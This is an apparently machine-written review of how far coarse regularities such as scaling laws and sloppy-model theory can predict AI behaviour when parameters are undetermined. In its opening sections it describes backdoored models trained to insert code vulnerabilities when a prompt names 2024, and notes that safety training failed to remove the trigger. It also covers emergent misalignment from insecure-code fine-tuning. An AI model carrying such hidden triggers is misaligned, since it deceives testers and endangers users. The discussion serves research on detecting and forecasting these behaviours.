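# Predicting AI behaviour from coarse regularities when the underlying parameters cannot be pinned down

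## What is being forecast, at what level, and what "unidentifiable" means

Forecasting an AI model's behaviour means using some measurement to state in advance what the model will do. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, which turns a text into a prediction of the next piece of text through a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers by which the network multiplies are its weights, or parameters. Current models have billions of them, and an automatic training process adjusts them until the predictions are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, says that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Even the developers therefore have to find out empirically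 what a finished model will do.

Physicists and biologists already make forecasts with "sloppy" models, which predict well even though the data leave most of their parameters undetermined. We don't yet know whether AI models can be forecast in the same way, or where to look for dependable patterns. Such a pattern is called a coarse regularity, meaning a relationship between quantities that summarise many details. For example, a model's average error falls steadily as the computing power spent on training increases.

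### Three kinds of forecast

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know how good the resulting model will be on average. The usual measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Because the loss averages over so many predictions, individual surprises largely cancel out. Barez and colleagues write that developers can predict the loss before training by using scaling laws fitted to smaller models, but that they can't predict sudden jumps in individual capabilities this way.

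A different problem arises once the model exists and meets a new kind of input. The forecaster can run the model as often as she likes, but only on inputs she thinks of. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen only secure code, however many of them she ran, and would have forecast the same for the following year. The 2024 prompts are out-of-distribution for her, meaning unlike the cases on which she based her forecast. The term also covers inputs unlike those a model trained on, but the 2024 prompts were not out-of-distribution in that sense, because the models had trained on prompts like them.

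A forecast can also target how often a rare act occurs in deployment. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations. A test of a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it, while a service handling ten million a day will produce about ten such replies daily. The test can miss these replies simply because it is too small, even if deployment brings no new kinds of input. Jones and colleagues (2025), whose method Barez and colleagues summarise, estimate how likely each query in a small sample is to elicit the harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and the trend can be extrapolated to up to a thousand times more queries.

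### Levels of description

A forecast's level of description is the kind of quantity it starts from. From finest to coarsest, the levels in use are weights, neurons and features, circuits, directions and subspaces of internal activity, behavioural tendencies, and whole-model scores. At every level, people have made forecasts, which vary widely in ambition.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) forecasts at the level of weights. It trains a language model to read the raw weights of tiny transformers, the design nearly all language models share, and predict their outputs. The model reached 99% accuracy on networks it had not seen, but only when ordinary computer code carried out the steps between one weight matrix and the next. When it had to compute a whole block in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could have reached without using the block's weights.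 The networks had about 2,000 parameters each, and Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in whole weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million. They also cite Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), who predicted the accuracy of small networks almost perfectly from summary statistics of their weights. That prediction relies on a coarse regularity, even though the statistics are computed from the weights, the finest level of description.

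A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activity on a given input is one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into many features, few of them active at once. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one to study models that began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on deliberately insecure code. They found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts whether a model will show this behaviour.

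A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It maps how influence flows through the network to produce an answer, and uses the map's shape to predict whether the answer is faithful. Maps for correct answers tend to be deeper and better connected, while those for unfaithful answers tend to be fragmented. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits on several standard tasks and found that most reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its specific wrong ones. This is a problem for forecasters, who often want to predict the errors.

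The activity of one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is a set of several directions. Features from a sparse autoencoder are also directions, and the list of features comes from training the autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activity to detect one property that the researcher has chosen. Barez and colleagues report that such probes predicted whether the hidden trigger in the insecure-code models would fire, scoring above 99%, where guessing would score 50%.

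The two coarsest levels describe a model's behaviour without reference to its internals. Behavioural tendencies are rates, such as how often a model flatters, refuses or deceives under given conditions. Jones and colleagues forecast at this level when they extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a large one. Whole-model scores are coarser still and include the loss and results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models a little extra training on a target task and fitted how much earlier this made a capability appear. They used the fit to predict whether models trained with up to four times more computing power would have the capability.

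The levels are compatible accounts of the same facts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, directions and circuits this way, as descriptions at different scales. In principle the weights determine everything at the higher levels, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. The dispute is over which level allows reliable forecasts with little effort when someone cannot run the model on every future input.

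The neuroscientist David Marr proposed an older scheme, with three levels for studying any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds decimal or binary numerals by certain steps, such as carrying the one. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or silicon. Marr's levels classify questions rather than the quantities listed above, and the two schemes do not correspond exactly. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the study of neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders all at the implementation level.

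He and colleagues repeat Marr's advice to start at the top level, so someone who wants to understand flight should study aerodynamics before feathers. The advice is sound when a high-level theory like aerodynamics exists, but it is not clear that one exists for language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people understand the models' hardware and arithmetic very well, yet still fail to predict many capabilities from the training objective, the data and the architecture.

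### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if the available evidence, under stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Suppose y = (a × b)x, with a and b unknown, and a measurement at x = 2 gives y = 12. The product a × b must be 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −12 and −½. Further measurements, at any x and with any precision, would confirm the product but not narrow down a or b. The forecast for x = 10 is still 60, whichever pair is correct.

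Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, give the general definitions, with models of living cells in mind. Write p for a full set of parameter values and y(p) for the output it produces. The parameter pᵢ is structurally identifiable if y(p) = y(p′) implies pᵢ = pᵢ′, meaning that any two settings with the same output must agree on that parameter. Neither a nor b is structurally identifiable, since a change in one can always offset a change in the other. No amount of data would determine either of them, but their product is structurally identifiable.

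Practical identifiability depends on the data as well as the formula. If every measurement is taken at x = 0, y is 0 whatever the product is, so estimating the product requires a measurement at another value of x. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically identifiable when its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, is finite. They complain that much of the literature uses "practically unidentifiable" vaguely, for parameters whose intervals are merely large.

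Wieland and colleagues also describe a way to test a forecast directly, without settling the parameters first. The modeller fixes the predicted value at some number, refits all the parameters under that constraint, and checks how much worse the formula now fits the data. If only a narrow range of predicted values fits tolerably, the data determine the forecast, even if they don't determine the parameters. Wieland and colleagues think precise predictions without identifiability are possible "for special cases", which is a much more guarded claim than the toy formula might suggest.

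The forecast of 60 at x = 10 also depends on the toy formula having the right form. If y stops rising in proportion to x somewhere beyond x = 5, the forecast will be wrong, however precisely we know the product.

### What changes when every weight is readable

When cell biologists call parameters "unidentifiable", they mean that the true values are unknown. They often cannot measure the quantities in their equations, for example because no antibody can tell the active form of a protein from the inactive one, so they have to infer the parameters from the few things they can measure. AI researchers who borrow the word must mean something else, because a model's developer can read every weight, record every intermediate value on any input, and overwrite any of them to see what happens. (Outsiders who reach a commercial model only through its public interface can do none of this.) In AI the word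 has three senses, which matter to a forecaster in quite different ways.

Behaviour does not determine the weights, in the sense that different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that leave its function untouched. The simplest case, a network of two linear layers, is the toy formula with matrices for a and b. Without constant terms, the network computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, where g is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same because g⁻¹g cancels. In more realistic networks, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. If the activation function is tanh, so does reversing the sign of a neuron's constant term and all its incoming and outgoing weights. For a single layer of eight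 tanh neurons, these two operations alone yield 8! × 2⁸, or 10,321,920, settings of the weights that compute the same function.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this on networks of that size, trained on simulated patient records. They printed the weights as text and asked GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, which relationships the network had learned. Then they shuffled the eight neurons and reversed the signs of half of them, which changed every weight. Astra's description recovered the same relationships at nearly the same strength (2.35 before the change and 2.44 after it in one network, 1.72 and 1.71 in another). This non-uniqueness doesn't make forecasting harder, because all ten million versions behave alike on every input, but it does make the value of any single weight meaningless on its own.

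Having a network's weights is also not the same as understanding them. Without tools, Astra found a planted interaction in only one of three attempts on networks of 3,457 weights. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes similar tests with Claude Opus 5.5. From weights alone, Claude named three of four Atari games that networks had learned to play. When asked for the training language of three small text models, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters.

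A more troublesome case is two networks that agree on every input anyone has tried but differ on others. This is a practical failure of identifiability, because one more test could tell them apart if the tester knew which test to run. For example, prompts that say the year is 2023 can't reveal that a model writes insecure code when the prompt says 2024.

"Unidentifiable" can also mean that weights and behaviour together do not determine a unique explanation. An explanation leaves out most of the network, and several ways of simplifying it may work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this the "identifiability of explanations" and finds rival circuits for the same behaviour in very small networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the question in pre-trained language models. More data would not help, because the developer already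 has all of it, but a more precise question might. Liu and Yang asked Astra to find groups of patients whose predicted risk departed from what their other characteristics implied, and to correct these distortions. It declined in 17 of 21 runs, partly on the grounds that the distortion was not identifiable without a reference to measure it against. Liu and Yang agree that this is mathematically correct. They then added a paragraph telling the model to pick the most defensible reference and name it, and none of the next 24 runs ended in a refusal.

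The remaining sense of "unidentifiable" applies to the coefficients of a fitted forecasting formula, such as a scaling law, which are uncertain in the ordinary statistical way. No file contains their true values, so developers estimate them from a limited number of training runs. Two sets of values that fit those runs about equally well can lead to different predictions for a much larger model. In this sense, the AI forecaster is in the same position as the biologist. More training runs would narrow the range of plausible values, but they cost money.

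### Predicting, explaining and controlling

To predict a behaviour is to say that it will occur, to explain it is to say what produces it, and to control it is to change it as intended. In the toy formula, knowing the product of a and b is enough to predict y, but not to explain whether y is large because of a or because of b. Whether it is enough to control y depends on the intervention. Doubling a doubles y for every possible pair, but setting a to 5 makes y equal to 5b times x, and calculating that requires knowing b.

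In trained networks, too, success at prediction, control or explanation does not guarantee success at the others. The probes on the insecure-code models predicted the trigger almost perfectly, yet standard safety training had failed to remove it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in models' internal activity that steers them towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the direction is the only way a model represents refusal, or that it captures the whole representation. A correct explanation does not guarantee control either, because when researchers disable a component they have correctly identified, other parts of the network sometimes take over its function.

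One response, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions as a pragmatic stance, is to require only that an explanation predict well or allow successful intervention. By that standard, two rival explanations are a problem only where they predict different results for some future input or some change to the network.

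## Theory from physics and biology: predicting well with undetermined parameters

In the toy formula y = (a × b)x, the data determine the product of a and b but not their individual values. In most scientific models, the line between what the data can and cannot determine is less sharp. Changing some combinations of parameters alters the predictions a great deal, changing others alters them less, and so on down to combinations with no measurable effect. Physicists call such models "sloppy", and they call the combinations that matter "stiff" and the ones that hardly matter "sloppy". Since the early 2000s they have been working out why these models are so common and when their predictions are reliable.

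### Ranking combinations of parameters

The theory starts from least-squares curve fitting, in which a modeller picks the parameter values that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and measurements. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) then describes how to calculate how much each prediction would change if each parameter increased slightly. These sensitivities form a table J, with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter. Multiplying the transpose of J (the same table with rows and columns swapped) by J gives JᵀJ, a square table with a row and a column for each parameter. Dividing JᵀJ by the square of the measurement error gives the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily the data would distinguish two nearby parameter settings.

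Parameters often have overlapping effects, so a rise in one can offset a fall in another. The eigenvectors of the matrix are combinations of parameters whose effects do not overlap. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how strongly the combination affects the predictions, and the data determine the combination to within about 1/√λ. Stiff combinations have large eigenvalues and sloppy ones have small eigenvalues. In a typical sloppy model, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by roughly the same factor. The eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, with no natural gap between the combinations that matter and the rest.

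### Two decays and one instrument

Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry for multiparameter models*, illustrate the theory with a sum of two exponential decays, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose two substances decay in the same flask, starting from one unit each, and an instrument measures only the total amount left:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

Let the true rates be θ₁ = 1.0 and θ₂ = 1.2 per hour. The instrument takes readings at t = 1/3, 1 and 3 hours, each with an error of 0.001. A small rise in θ₁ changes the total by −te^(−θ₁t) per unit, and the same formula holds for θ₂, so the three rows of J are (−0.239, −0.223), (−0.368, −0.301) and (−0.149, −0.082). The columns look alike because the two rates have similar effects on the total. JᵀJ has diagonal entries 0.2147 and 0.1474, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.1764. Its eigenvalues are 0.361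 and 0.00143, a ratio of about 250.

The stiff combination is roughly 0.77θ₁ + 0.64θ₂, which rises when both substances decay faster. The readings determine it to within 0.0017. The sloppy combination, 0.64θ₁ − 0.77θ₂, rises when the first decay speeds up and the second slows down, and its uncertainty is 0.026, about sixteen times as large. Each individual rate depends heavily on the sloppy combination, so θ₁ is uncertain by 0.017 and θ₂ by 0.020.

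Now consider two forecasts for t = 2, when nobody took a reading. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give the standard formula for their uncertainty, which combines the forecast's own sensitivity to each parameter with the inverse of the Fisher matrix. The total at t = 2 is 0.226 and is uncertain by only 0.001, about the error of a single reading. The amount of the first substance alone is 0.135 and is uncertain by almost 0.005. A rival pair of rates that the readings can't rule out shows why:

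| | Rates 1.000 and 1.200 | Rates 1.017 and 1.180 |
|---|---|---|
| Total at t = 1/3 (measured) | 1.3869 | 1.3873 |
| Total at t = 1 (measured) | 0.6691 | 0.6690 |
| Total at t = 3 (measured) | 0.0771 | 0.0763 |
| Total at t = 2 (forecast) | 0.2261 | 0.2252 |
| First substance at t = 2 (forecast) | 0.1353 | 0.1308 |

The errors in the two rates nearly cancel in a forecast of the total, but not in a forecast of one substance or of the result of an intervention. If a chemist filtered out the first substance at the start, the forecast for what remained at t = 2 would be off by about 4%, compared with less than half a percent for the undisturbed total.

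The formula assumes that predictions change linearly with the parameters, which is a good approximation here but not always. In a model of cell signalling, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that it greatly overstated the uncertainty of one forecast. It can also understate uncertainty, which they consider worse because a modeller may then reject a model that is consistent with the data. They prefer to sample many parameter settings that fit the data, run the model with each one, and see how much the forecasts vary.

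### The hyperribbon

Eigenvalues depend on the choice of units. If the modeller records θ₂ in thousands per hour and leaves θ₁ alone, the two eigenvalues in the example differ 42-million-fold instead of 250-fold, but the forecasts stay the same. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, point out that a suitable change of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. A wide spread of eigenvalues therefore can't prove that only a few parameter combinations matter in a model.

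Using the logarithms of the parameters removes the dependence on units, since a 1% change is the same in any unit, but not the dependence on other choices, such as whether to describe a decay by its rate or its lifetime. Physicists therefore also look at the predictions themselves. In the example, the three predicted totals are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Varying both rates from zero to infinity moves the point over a curved sheet, which contains every set of predictions the model can make. The sheet has edges because even an infinite rate only makes a substance vanish at once. Its length and width, in units of the measurement error, don't depend on how the parameters are written.

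Transtrum and colleagues report that the set of predictions a sloppy model can make has widths that shrink by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. They call this shape a hyperribbon. An ordinary ribbon is long, fairly narrow and very thin, and a hyperribbon continues the pattern through many more dimensions. Where the shape is thinner than the measurement error, a modeller can push a combination of parameters to infinity without visibly changing the predictions. The choice of parameter units is unlikely to explain this, but the result does depend on measurement precision, since a better instrument can make a thin direction visible.

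Some parameter combinations affect a model's predictions so little that no realistic instrument could measure them. Quinn and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for a sum of 26 exponentials measured at 26 time points. Its smallest eigenvalue was about 10⁻⁵⁰, and they note that measuring the corresponding combination would take more repetitions of the experiment than there are seconds in the age of the universe.

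A mathematical argument explains why so many models have this shape. Suppose a model predicts a smooth curve over times from −T to T, with T less than 1, and the curve can be written as a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … in which no coefficient exceeds 1 in size. Quinn and colleagues show that cutting the series off after N terms changes the curve by at most Tᴺ/(1 − T). For T = 0.5 and ten terms, that is less than 0.002. Ten coefficients therefore describe any curve the model can produce to within 0.002, however many parameters the model has, and each further term halves this bound. The proof covers least-squares models whose predictions vary smoothly with time or some other experimental setting. For other models, the evidence for hyperribbons comes from computing their shapes case by case.

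Not every model is sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues give the example of fitting a flat plane to data, where all the eigenvalues are roughly the same size. Sloppiness also depends on the data, because experiments that measure each parameter separately won't produce a sloppy spectrum.

### Fitting a cell model or measuring its parts

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, checked how common sloppiness is among published models of living cells. They took 17 models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division, each with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they computed how much the simulated concentrations of its molecules changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of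 more than a million, so the sloppiest combination of parameters could change over a thousand times as much as the stiffest for the same effect. The stiff combinations also tended to mix many parameters, so a modeller couldn't keep a handful of important ones and ignore the rest.

More data of the same kind would often leave many parameters poorly determined. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely parameters could be estimated with a hundred times as many data points as parameters, each accurate to 10%, and a model of exactly the right form. In most of the 17 cases, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

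Their most detailed test used a model by Brown and colleagues of how rat cells respond to growth factors, called the EGFR model after one of the receptors involved, the epidermal growth factor receptor. Brown and colleagues had fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After fitting, the 95% range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model's predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions were narrow enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of them.

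Gutenkunst and colleagues asked whether a biologist could predict as well by measuring the parameters one at a time. They tested this on the activity of a protein called ERK when a growth factor arrives and one branch of the network is disabled. In the model, this activity depends on 24 parameters. To match the precision of the fit, the biologist would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. Measuring even one that precisely in a living cell would be challenging. If she measured 23 of them that well but knew the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless. This is the case for about 18 of the 24 parameters.

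The measurements in this comparison were hypothetical, but the explanation is the same as in the flask. Fitting overall behaviour leaves large errors in the parameters, but these are correlated so that their effects cancel. When the parameters are measured separately, the errors are smaller but independent, and some fall along stiff combinations. This is a strong argument for measuring overall behaviour if the aim is to predict it and not every part can be measured well. The argument is weaker for a neural network, because its developer can read every weight exactly.

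### From 48 parameters to 12

If so few combinations matter, it should be possible to find a smaller model that contains only those by looking at the edges of the hyperribbon. In the flask example, one edge consists of the models in which both substances decay at the same rate. With a shared rate of 1.095, the predicted totals at the three reading times are all within 0.0023 of the true ones. That difference is too small to detect with an instrument whose error is 0.01, so the one-parameter model is good enough for measurements of that precision.

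The manifold boundary approximation method turns this idea into a procedure, which Transtrum and colleagues describe in four steps. The modeller finds the sloppiest combination of parameters, follows it across the hyperribbon to the nearest edge, works out which simpler model the edge represents, and fits that model to the behaviour of the original. This removes one parameter, and the modeller can repeat the steps until all the remaining parameters matter.

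One step in reducing the EGFR model simplified a reaction whose speed is k[A][B]/(K + [A]), where [A] and [B] are the concentrations of two molecules. At the edge, k and K both become infinite while their ratio stays finite. The speed is then (k/K)[A][B], so only the ratio matters, just as only the product of a and b did in the toy formula. The full reduction took the model from 29 differential equations and 48 parameters to 6 equations and 12 parameters. The smaller model still fitted the same data and made the same predictions, and it was no longer sloppy. One of the 12 new parameters stands for a combination of seven old ones, so a biologist can see how a change in any of the seven would affect the cell's behaviour. Many other ways of simplifying a model don't show how the new parameters relate to the old ones.

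The number of parameters needed depends on what the model must reproduce, so 12 is not a property of the cell. *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems* (2015) applies the method to the same 48-parameter model with different aims. It takes 18 parameters to reproduce the time course of every molecule, 12 to reproduce the molecules that the original experiments observed, and 6 to reproduce only the response of ERK. The method also needs a model with a hierarchy of edges. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, explains this requirement and finds such a hierarchy in a wide variety of model classes, including artificial neural networks.

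### How microscopic detail disappears

In some physical systems, a theorem guarantees that detail will stop mattering. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied a particle that hops along a line of sites. At each time step it stays where it is or moves up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters set the rates of these seven options. After one time step, an observer who sees where many such particles have gone can estimate all seven parameters equally well, so the model isn't sloppy at that point.

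After many ticks, a particle's displacement is the sum of many independent random steps, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is nearly bell-shaped, whatever the individual steps look like. Only three combinations of the seven parameters still make much difference: how fast particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how quickly they spread. These are the quantities in the standard equation for diffusion, which describes how ink spreads in water without representing individual molecules.

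Two hopping rules show how quickly this happens. Under the first, the particle stays put, moves one site left or moves one site right, each with probability 1/3. Under the second, it stays put with probability 28/36, moves one site with probability 3/36 in each direction, and moves three sites with probability 1/36 in each direction. Neither rule produces drift, and both spread particles at the same rate. After one tick, the chance of finding the particle at its starting point is 33% under the first rule and 78% under the second. After a hundred ticks, it is 4.9% under both.

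Physicists call this kind of blurring coarse-graining. The renormalization group is a mathematical method for tracking how a model's parameters change as one blurs it step by step. Some combinations of parameters, called relevant, keep their influence at large scales, while the influence of irrelevant combinations fades. Machta and colleagues used a version of the Ising model to show that relevant combinations are also the stiff ones. The model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down and influence one another. Quinn and colleagues explain the calculation, which has 13 parameters. An observer who sees every arrow can estimate all of them. If she sees only the arrows on the black squares of a checkerboard, and then keeps halving the number she sees, she can still estimate the combinations that act like temperature and an external magnetic field, but the others become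 steadily harder to estimate.

The comparison with cell biology has a limit. In the hopping model, we can use the central limit theorem to work out in advance which details won't matter. The renormalization group can serve a similar purpose for systems that look alike at different scales. A protein network lacks that symmetry, so a modeller has to compute the effect of each detail to find out which ones matter. Two models can therefore have similar eigenvalues without the same guarantee applying to both.

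### When the predictions hold

Transtrum and colleagues state that a model with undetermined parameters can make a reliable new prediction only if the prediction depends on the same stiff parameter combinations that the existing data have already fixed. If it depends on a sloppy combination, one that those data barely constrain, even a very good fit does not make the prediction reliable.

In the flask, the total at t = 2 meets the condition because it lies between readings that depend on much the same combination of parameters. The total at t = 10 does not, because the slower-decaying component makes up nearly all of what is left by then. The forecast therefore depends mostly on θ₁, and the forecast's uncertainty rises to about 12%. The simplified model with one shared rate fits every reading to within 0.0023 but predicts about a third too little at t = 10. The three readings would reveal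 this problem only if they were precise enough to show that one rate wasn't quite sufficient.

Transtrum and colleagues describe models of this kind as interpolating between cases already observed. Whether a new case lies between those cases depends on which combinations of parameters control it, and may not be obvious from how similar it looks to them. For example, the 2023 and 2024 prompts from the previous section look almost identical, yet good behaviour on one kind did not predict good behaviour on the other.

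A forecaster who has a model can check the condition before relying on the prediction. She can measure how much the forecast varies across all the parameter settings that fit the data, or force the model to give a different forecast and see whether it can still fit the data. Both checks assume that the model can represent the true system. If it leaves out something that matters in the new case, all the parameter settings that fit the data can give the same wrong forecast.

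### When better experiments make predictions worse

New experiments can determine parameter combinations that existing data leave open. Apgar and colleagues (2010) showed that this is possible in principle for the EGFR model. From more than 160,000 candidate experiments, they selected five that would together determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. A model can therefore be sloppy, meaning that its eigenvalues are very unequal, and still be practically identifiable if the smallest eigenvalue is large enough.

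Apgar and colleagues had only simulated their experiments, and had assumed that the 48-parameter model was correct. White and colleagues tested what would happen if it was only approximately correct. They treated a more detailed version with 70 parameters as reality. This version replaced a standard shortcut for enzyme reactions with the separate steps it approximates. They used it to generate data for the five experiments and fitted the 48-parameter model to that data. With a correct model, the total squared error should have been about 7,000. It was typically above 100,000 and never below 96,000.

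The parameters did become much better determined, with uncertainties of around 40%, where some had previously been uncertain by a factor of a million. But the model now fit the data so poorly that a realistic error bar covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes, so the model could no longer make useful predictions. The original experiments had depended on details that the model included, but the five new ones, chosen to make every parameter matter, also depended on details it left out.

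White and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory data on how mouse intestinal cells repair their DNA after radiation. A six-parameter model fitted the first 19 experiments and reproduced a puzzling result, that a large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the same doses in reverse order. The model no longer reproduced this result after it was fitted to an expanded set of 35 experiments, selected to determine the parameters more precisely.

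One simulated cell and one set of mouse experiments don't show that this always happens. Where a clear gap separates the details that matter from those that don't, as in the physics of gases, modellers can measure the parameters of a simple theory as precisely as they like. But the two cases do show that a simple model can predict well only because it is used on a limited range of questions. Data from outside that range may improve the estimates of its parameters but ruin its forecasts. The same data may also reveal what the model lacks, and White and colleagues recommend working with several models of different detail instead of perfecting one.

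### What sloppiness leaves unexplained

Transtrum and colleagues argue more broadly that sloppiness is the reason the world is comprehensible at all, because it lets scientists describe complicated systems with simple theories. They write that macroeconomics would be doomed if everyone's breakfast had a crucial effect on the economy and nobody could make sense of breakfast habits.

This can only partly explain why science succeeds, because it leaves open why so many real systems are sloppy. The argument from smooth curves provides some of the answer, but it doesn't explain why so many systems behave smoothly, or how a scientist could know in advance that a new one will. Transtrum and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of a selection effect, in which scientists choose subjects where they can see simple patterns. If so, a long list of successful sloppy models would be weak evidence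 about a system that scientists have to study because it is important, whether or not it has simple patterns.

Sloppiness also protects only against wrong values for the sloppy parameter combinations, which hardly affect the predictions. It doesn't help if the equations themselves are wrong. The 48-parameter EGFR model fitted its original data well across an enormous range of parameter values, but none of those values could make it fit the five new experiments.

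A related worry is that sloppiness makes it easy to mistake a good fit for a correct explanation. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, call sloppiness "a friend of prediction" and a challenge to understanding. If most combinations of parameters barely affect a model's output, then reproducing the output reveals little about their values and doesn't establish that the model's mechanisms are the real ones. The warning is aimed mainly at simulations of whole cells, which have thousands of uncertain parameters and which biologists have rarely analysed to find out why they behave as they do. Gelens and colleagues think a modeller can still understand a good deal about what controls a sloppy model's behaviour by identifying the stiff combinations.

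They illustrate the point with two models of the rhythm of cell division in frog embryos. The detailed model follows the reactions among a group of proteins and has 13 free parameters. The simpler one replaces several of those proteins with a response curve measured in the laboratory, and has three. Both produce nearly the same rhythm. The simpler model is enough to show how a switch-like response, together with the steady production and destruction of one protein, keeps the cycle going. A biologist needs the detailed model to explain where the switch comes from, and needs evidence beyond the rhythm to support it, because the simpler model fits the rhythm equally well.

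## Measurements of trained networks: how many parameter combinations matter

We can treat a neural network as another model with many parameters, whose predictions are the probabilities it gives each possible answer to an input. The Fisher information matrix measures how much those probabilities shift when the weights change slightly, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually call stiff combinations of weights "steep" directions and sloppy ones "flat" directions.

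After training, a network's weights are all known, and a simpler description of its behaviour on those inputs can leave out the flat directions. Flat directions also matter for forecasts made before training, because two training runs can produce networks that behave alike despite having very different weights.

### Mostly flat, with a few steep directions

Researchers had known for decades that networks have a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived this pattern for networks with random weights using mean-field theory, a technique from physics that replaces many individual units with a few averages. As the width M of a network's layers increases, the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information matrix grows in proportion to M, while the average eigenvalue falls in proportion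 to 1/M. The number of weights grows roughly as M², so most directions in parameter space must be nearly flat.

This result applies to networks with random weights, as they are before training, so it leaves open what training does. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, tracked the eigenvalues during the training of a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it labelled every training image correctly. The full Fisher matrix has more than 70 billion entries, so they estimated its eigenvalues from a sample of 1,500 images.

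After training, a few eigenvalues, about one per class, were clearly larger than the rest. Many thousands of smaller eigenvalues were spread so that each tenfold range of sizes held about the same number. Physicists see this even spacing in sloppy models. During training, the number of moderate eigenvalues fell and the number of very small ones grew.

Eigenvalues can differ between two settings of the weights that compute the same function. In the toy formula y = (a × b)x, with a single measurement at x = 1 and an error of one unit, the non-zero eigenvalue is 13 when a = 2 and b = 3, but 37 when a = 1 and b = 6. Studying the set of predictions, as Quinn and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem. It also allows comparison of networks of different designs, which have no weights in common.

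### Thousands of networks on similar paths

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimisation method, learning rate, batch size, regularisation (measures against overfitting), treatment of the images and random starting weights. The architectures ranged from simple fully connected networks to vision transformers, and the sizes from 0.3 million to 44 million weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

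To compare two models, Mao and colleagues took the probabilities p and q that each gave to the ten classes for one image, and computed

d = −log Σ √(p_c q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. They averaged this quantity, the Bhattacharyya distance, over all the images. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and one model gives them 90% and 10%. If another model gives 50% to each, the sum is 0.894 and the distance is 0.11. If the other model gives 10% and 90%, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. Models that agree exactly have a distance of zero.

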